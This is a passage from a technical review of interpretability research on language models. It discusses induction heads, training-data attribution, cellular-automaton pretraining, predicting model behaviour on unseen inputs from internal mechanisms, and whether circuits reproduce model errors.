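The causal evidence comes from small models. Olsson and colleagues found strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models with only attention layers. In small models with MLP layers, ablation clearly showed that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but gave weaker evidence that they account for most of it. For larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together.

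The score is also a broad measure, whereas "in-context learning" often means few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task shown by the examples. Ablations in 12 models showed that few-shot performance depends mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

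Symbol tasks are still relevant, although this result limits the importance of ordinary induction heads. The symbolic induction heads found with ABA and ABB patterns are largely the same as function-vector heads, so that task may have isolated a mechanism that few-shot learning also uses. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training. They suggest that learning to copy tokens helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. If so, induction heads could be important for acquiring few-shot learning even if the finished model relies mostly on other heads.

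Models copy ordinary text by meaning as well as token by token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified concept-level induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word even when it consists of several tokens. These heads matter for tasks such as translating words, while token-level induction heads matter for copying nonsense exactly. Ablating the token-level heads led models to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word, so the two kinds of heads can work independently.

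The usual test for induction heads, a repeated sequence of random tokens, mainly detects token-level copying, because random tokens have no meaning to copy. The test identifies a mechanism that models also use in ordinary text, but it can't measure how much of the copying in ordinary text depends on that mechanism.

### Repetitive text in the training data

Researchers can also ask which parts of ordinary text lead a model to develop induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each passage in the training data strengthened particular heads in Pythia models. Their method uses this formula:

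influence = −(gradient of the loss on the passage)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the head's score)

The gradients measure how small changes in the head's parameters affect the loss and the score. H measures the curvature of the training loss with respect to those parameters. A positive influence means that giving the passage more weight in training should strengthen the head.

The most influential passages were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, computer code, database entries and meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters. To check these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters during the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the data, made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random passages had no comparable effect.

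They then used a language model to describe the patterns in 2,000 influential passages and write programs that generated similar text. They inserted this synthetic text into the training data. The table shows the induction scores at the end of the training period they studied.

| Model size | Ordinary data | With synthetic text | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
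| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

In all four rows, the synthetic text was based on passages that influenced the smallest model. Text based on the 160-million-parameter model's own influential passages raised that model's score by only 2.6%. The smallest model was therefore useful for identifying text that helps larger ones, at least within this narrow range of sizes.

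These figures show that the heads developed faster, but not necessarily that they were stronger in the finished model. In the earlier experiments, models trained with influential passages removed or duplicated eventually reached similar scores. Heads also continued to develop when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in one part of training. Repetitive passages seem to speed up a process that ordinary text also supports.

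The in-context learning score on Wikipedia text improved when duplicating passages strengthened the induction heads and worsened when removing passages weakened them. This adds to the causal evidence from Olsson and colleagues because the models learned from natural text and had an unmodified architecture. But repetitive passages could also improve in-context learning in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may have contributed. They also identified influential passages for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models because it would have cost too much.

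### Learning from cellular automata before text

The synthetic passages in that experiment still imitated web documents. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used data with no connection to language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change by the same rule, based on the states of neighboring cells. The grids in this study were 12 by 12, and each cell had ten possible states. A small neural network with random weights supplied a new rule for each sequence.

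Lee and colleagues divided each grid into two-by-two blocks, treated each block as a token, and trained a transformer to predict the next token. Each sequence follows a different rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids rather than memorize it. After the model had trained on 164 million tokens, they replaced the layers that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, kept the other weights, and trained the model on ordinary text or code.

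The table gives perplexity for models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Initial training | Web text | Mathematical web text | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Ordinary web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

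The models in the last three rows had the same amount of initial training. Initial training on cellular automata gave better results than initial training on about ten times as much ordinary text. In a model with 3 billion parameters, perplexity was still about 6% lower after training on 98 billion tokens of text, so the benefit lasted beyond the first steps. The improvements on reasoning tests were smaller. For example, the share of grade-school math problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

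To find out which weights were responsible for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of them to random values before training on text. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance the most for both web text and code. Keeping the MLP weights made performance slightly worse on web text and made little difference for code. This fits the idea that attention learns general ways of finding and combining information, while MLP layers store more about a particular kind of data.

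The benefit of the attention weights depended on what the model had learned, not just on their overall statistics. Lee and colleagues tested this on a 400-million-parameter model by drawing new random weights with similar overall statistics. Perplexity on web text was 17.77 with these weights, hardly better than the 17.83 without any initial training, while the original weights gave 16.32.

Induction heads may be part of the explanation. After training on cellular automata, the models had 22 times as many heads that attended to the right place in repeated sequences as models with random weights. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of heads in the random models passed, which means roughly 22% passed after training. But the researchers measured only where the heads attended, not whether the heads copied the next token, and did not make the same comparison with models trained on text.

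The experiment shows that a model can learn something from meaningless data that helps it process language, but it doesn't show that induction heads are responsible. Researchers could test this by resetting only the induction-like heads before training on text. If most of the benefit disappeared, that would suggest that what these heads learned from the synthetic data improves performance on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu's large training runs similarly show how well models perform, but not which mechanism is responsible.

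### What carries over from grokking

The study of modular addition also found that the model memorized its training sums first and answered unseen sums accurately only much later, a pattern called grokking. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have not shown that the quantitative results of grokking studies transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. The two settings differ in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes through the data. The small model saw the same 3,800 or so sums about 10,000 times before it generalized. Developers usually train large models on far more text with far fewer repetitions, so there is no reason to expect the same delay.

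Arithmetic also seems to develop differently in Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of the model from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, and those still present at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution in earlier versions. Ablating the neurons that matched a prompt greatly reduced accuracy throughout, so heuristics already seemed to be the main mechanism at step 23,000. The results don't rule out that the model memorized sums before then.

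The general observation that a mechanism can develop before performance improves has more support outside grokking. In the experiments with invented biographies, attention patterns useful for recall formed before the model's knowledge of individuals began to improve. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result by Angelica Chen and colleagues in models that fill in missing words. Attention to grammatical relations emerged before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing this attention delayed the improvement.

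A mechanism can develop gradually even when performance improves suddenly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behavior, and their combined effect produced a sharp change in performance. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the passages that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly through the training data, even though the heads' scores rose abruptly. Passages from before, during and after the rise were all effective when the researchers inserted them into the critical period.

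## Whether a mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs

If researchers understand how a model performs a task, they should be able to predict what it will do with inputs they have not studied, including which ones it will get wrong. Most studies instead intervene on components while the model runs on the kind of prompts used to find the circuit, and check that the output changes as expected. A circuit that passes this easier test may still not predict behaviour on new inputs, since circuits often don't transfer even between variants of one task.

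### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the behavior of 270 small transformers they had trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a valid string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule adds that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones.

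| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (())() | Valid | Valid | Training |
| (()))) | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
|)(() | Valid | Invalid | Test only |

The models had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, weight decay and random seed. Each classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they disagreed about the test strings. Sixty-six models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket. That shortcut would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in training, so these models evidently didn't rely on it there, and checking their answers to familiar strings could not have revealed it.

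Li and colleagues instead examined attention from the end of familiar strings, where the model gives its answer. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by then, as at the third bracket of "())(()". A head tracks violations if it gives every violation more attention than any other position, or if it gives every violation less. Violations matter for the nesting rule but not the counting rule, so a model with such a head should be more likely to follow the nesting rule.

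Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings, and 68% of the models that rejected more than half had the head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 2% of all the two-layer models leaned towards counting. A fairer measure is how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives this score for models that Li and colleagues held back.

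| Predictor | Models held back at random | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head that tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who already knows how similar models behave can predict a model's behavior on new inputs better from its training settings than from its internals. The heads become useful when the settings are new. The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted behavior slightly better than the heads did, without any reference to nesting. But the classifier that used them had to learn from models whose behavior on the test strings was known, whereas knowing what a head tracks is enough to suggest a prediction.

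### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Wen and colleagues had proved that a transformer can match brackets with uniform attention, so this constraint doesn't make the rule impossible to follow.

Li and colleagues found that the effect of flattening a model's attention depended on the type of head it had. Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is one, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Flattening attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less and models with sign-matching heads follow it more. The sign-matching heads had apparently been suppressing the rule, even though models that had them were more likely to follow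 it. Flattening one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

The presence of a head can predict that a model will follow the rule even if the head doesn't help it do so, because prediction and ablation involve different comparisons. Ablation shows how one model would behave without the head, while prediction requires only that models with the head tend to follow the rule. Similarly, cars with powerful brakes tend to be fast, although brakes slow a car down. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

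The reversal depends on how Li and colleagues classified the heads. It appeared when they used attention on the test strings. When they used attention on familiar strings, as they did to make predictions in advance, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the test strings, which may account for the difference. Heads classified on the test strings also predicted the nesting rule well, so a head can predict a rule that it weakens. But the evidence that the advance predictions relied on such heads is weaker.

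The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a researcher who ablates a component on familiar prompts and sees no effect has little reason to conclude that it's unimportant on other prompts.

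### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues also studied 79 six-layer transformers that turn statements into questions. For example, "The cat does like the birds that do sing" becomes "Does the cat like the birds that do sing?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules move the same word in the training sentences, but they move different words in "The cat that doesn't purr does sleep", where only the main-clause rule produces a grammatical question.

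Some heads in the first three layers attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% (about 45) favored the main-clause rule on the test sentences. These made up 85% of all the models that favored it, which implies that about 8 of the 20 models without such a head did too. The presence of such a head therefore helps predict which rule a model favors, but much less decisively than in the two- and three-layer bracket models.

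The reason for the prediction is also weaker here, because the main clause's auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head that attends to it could equally be tracking the first auxiliary. Ablating these heads changed behavior on the test sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule in this test. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such a reversal is possible, not as a general result.

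In both experiments, the researchers knew which rules a model might have learned and could compare many models trained on the same task. Someone studying a single commercial model usually has neither advantage.

### Predicting which answers are correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which prompts a single pretrained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly. They used five tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), and changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. Replacing the names in IOI with names from another language, for example, lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%.

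Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses activation patching. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the key variable is whether the correct name comes first or second in the prompt.

1. On familiar prompts, the researchers use distributed alignment search to find the directions in the model's activations that represent this variable.
2. They take the activation along those directions from a new prompt and patch it into many familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
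3. They count how often the patched prompts give the expected answer. If the variable should be "first", each patched prompt should produce its own first name.

If the model nearly always outputs the expected name on the patched prompts, it has represented the variable clearly in the new prompt, so its answer to that prompt is probably right. Huang and colleagues infer the variable's expected value from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it. Inferring it from the prompt requires knowing the task's rule, and a researcher who knows the rule could simply check the answer. The method is therefore more useful when the value can be inferred from the model's answer alone.

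They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes, which are classifiers trained on familiar prompts to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some probes use the directions that represent the key variable, and others use the remaining, background directions. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is again chance. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions.

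| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on background directions | Probe on key variables | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.631 | 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.541 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Fact recall, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions (MMLU), distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
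| Instruction following, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. Comparing the two probes is a better test of whether causal features matter, because they apply the same method to different features. The probe on key variables scored higher than the background probe in seven settings and negligibly lower in two. In the remaining setting, IOI with reworded sentences, it scored 0.665 and the background probe scored 0.749. Causal features therefore help in most cases, but some of counterfactual simulation's success must come from the patching itself.

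The advantage of causal methods over confidence is smallest where researchers know least about the mechanism. On ordinary MMLU questions, confidence was a slightly better predictor than any of the causal methods. Huang and colleagues point out that questions about law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the variable they could locate covers only a small part of what the model has to do.

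They also found that some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They think this is because the model computes these representations easily whether or not it answers correctly. For instance, a model that gets an IOI sentence wrong may still have represented both names correctly.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Li and colleagues contrast their results with those of Huang and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each would follow, while Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one model and predicted which it would answer correctly. An attention head could help distinguish nesting models from counting models without helping to predict which strings a single model will get right.

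The studies also differ in what they count as causal. Sign-matching heads change the bracket models' answers, so they are causally relevant even though they push against the nesting rule. Only the heads in the question-forming models predicted behaviour without detectably affecting it, and another component may have compensated when Li and colleagues removed them. The results are compatible if a causal role makes a feature more likely to remain a good predictor on new inputs but is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Researchers could check this by applying counterfactual simulation to the bracket models and comparing both kinds of prediction on the same strings.

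*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that would test predictions on much harder tasks. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe of the model's internal state was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probe used no knowledge of the mechanism, so its weak result provides little evidence about causal features. The organizers plan to publish the final results in December 2026.

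### Circuits and the model's mistakes

An account of a mechanism should also explain why the model sometimes fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether published and newly found circuits choose the same answer as the full model, separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The table shows the results for IOI in GPT-2 small under mean ablation.

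| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduce fewer of the errors than random guessing between the two names, which would reproduce half.

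Faithfulness barely reflects whether a circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes, because the model makes so few. It chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would match it 99.1% of the time without reproducing a single error. The average logit difference would also barely change. If the model preferred the wrong name by 0.5 in each of those 884 sentences and the circuit preferred the right name by 0.5, the circuit's average would be less than 0.01 higher than the model's, which is about 3.5.

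The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits miss them. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B on hard science questions, where 38.4% of the examples were errors. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers might also be chosen by such small margins that any small disturbance would reverse them. On some of the science questions, the gap shrank or disappeared when they compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. On IOI the gap remained, with the circuit found by hand reproducing 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones.

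To study these errors, they searched for heads missing from the original IOI circuit. The search used 42,584 training prompts, including 463 that the model got wrong, and rewarded additions that reproduced errors without changing many correct answers. The final circuit restored heads at 63 additional positions. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

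The added heads seem to contain specific information about why the model fails. Adding them more than tripled the size of the circuit, and a larger circuit should reproduce more errors, since the whole model reproduces all of them. But random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

Part of that information concerns the object being given. In one example, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model answers "Courtney". The added heads pass information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues patched only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit produced the model's wrong answer in 120 of the 137 newly explained cases. Replacing what the added heads read from the object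 word with what they would read from "snack" restored the right name in 107 cases. The object is irrelevant to the IOI rule, so a circuit that implements only that rule cannot explain these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object causes them.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* also found that the failure rate varied with the object in the prompt. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave away "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 prompts with seven other objects. These failures may differ from the ones Zhang and colleagues studied, because its audit let the model write any word and counted everything except the right name as wrong.

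The audit used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were more active when the model failed. The strongest was labeled as relating to cryptographic keys, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Removing this feature didn't help, which counts against the explanation that the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the choice of name. Accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers repeated the audit with four other random samples of prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed high, but the cryptographic-keys feature was never the strongest again.

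A classifier using the 100 strongest features predicted failures well, scoring 0.927 on the same scale as before, but one using the model's raw activations scored 0.929. Both probably succeed largely by detecting the word "keys". The researchers tested them on held-back prompts with the same eight objects, so the scores don't show whether either classifier would predict failures on a new object. Holding back all the prompts about one object at a time would be a better test.
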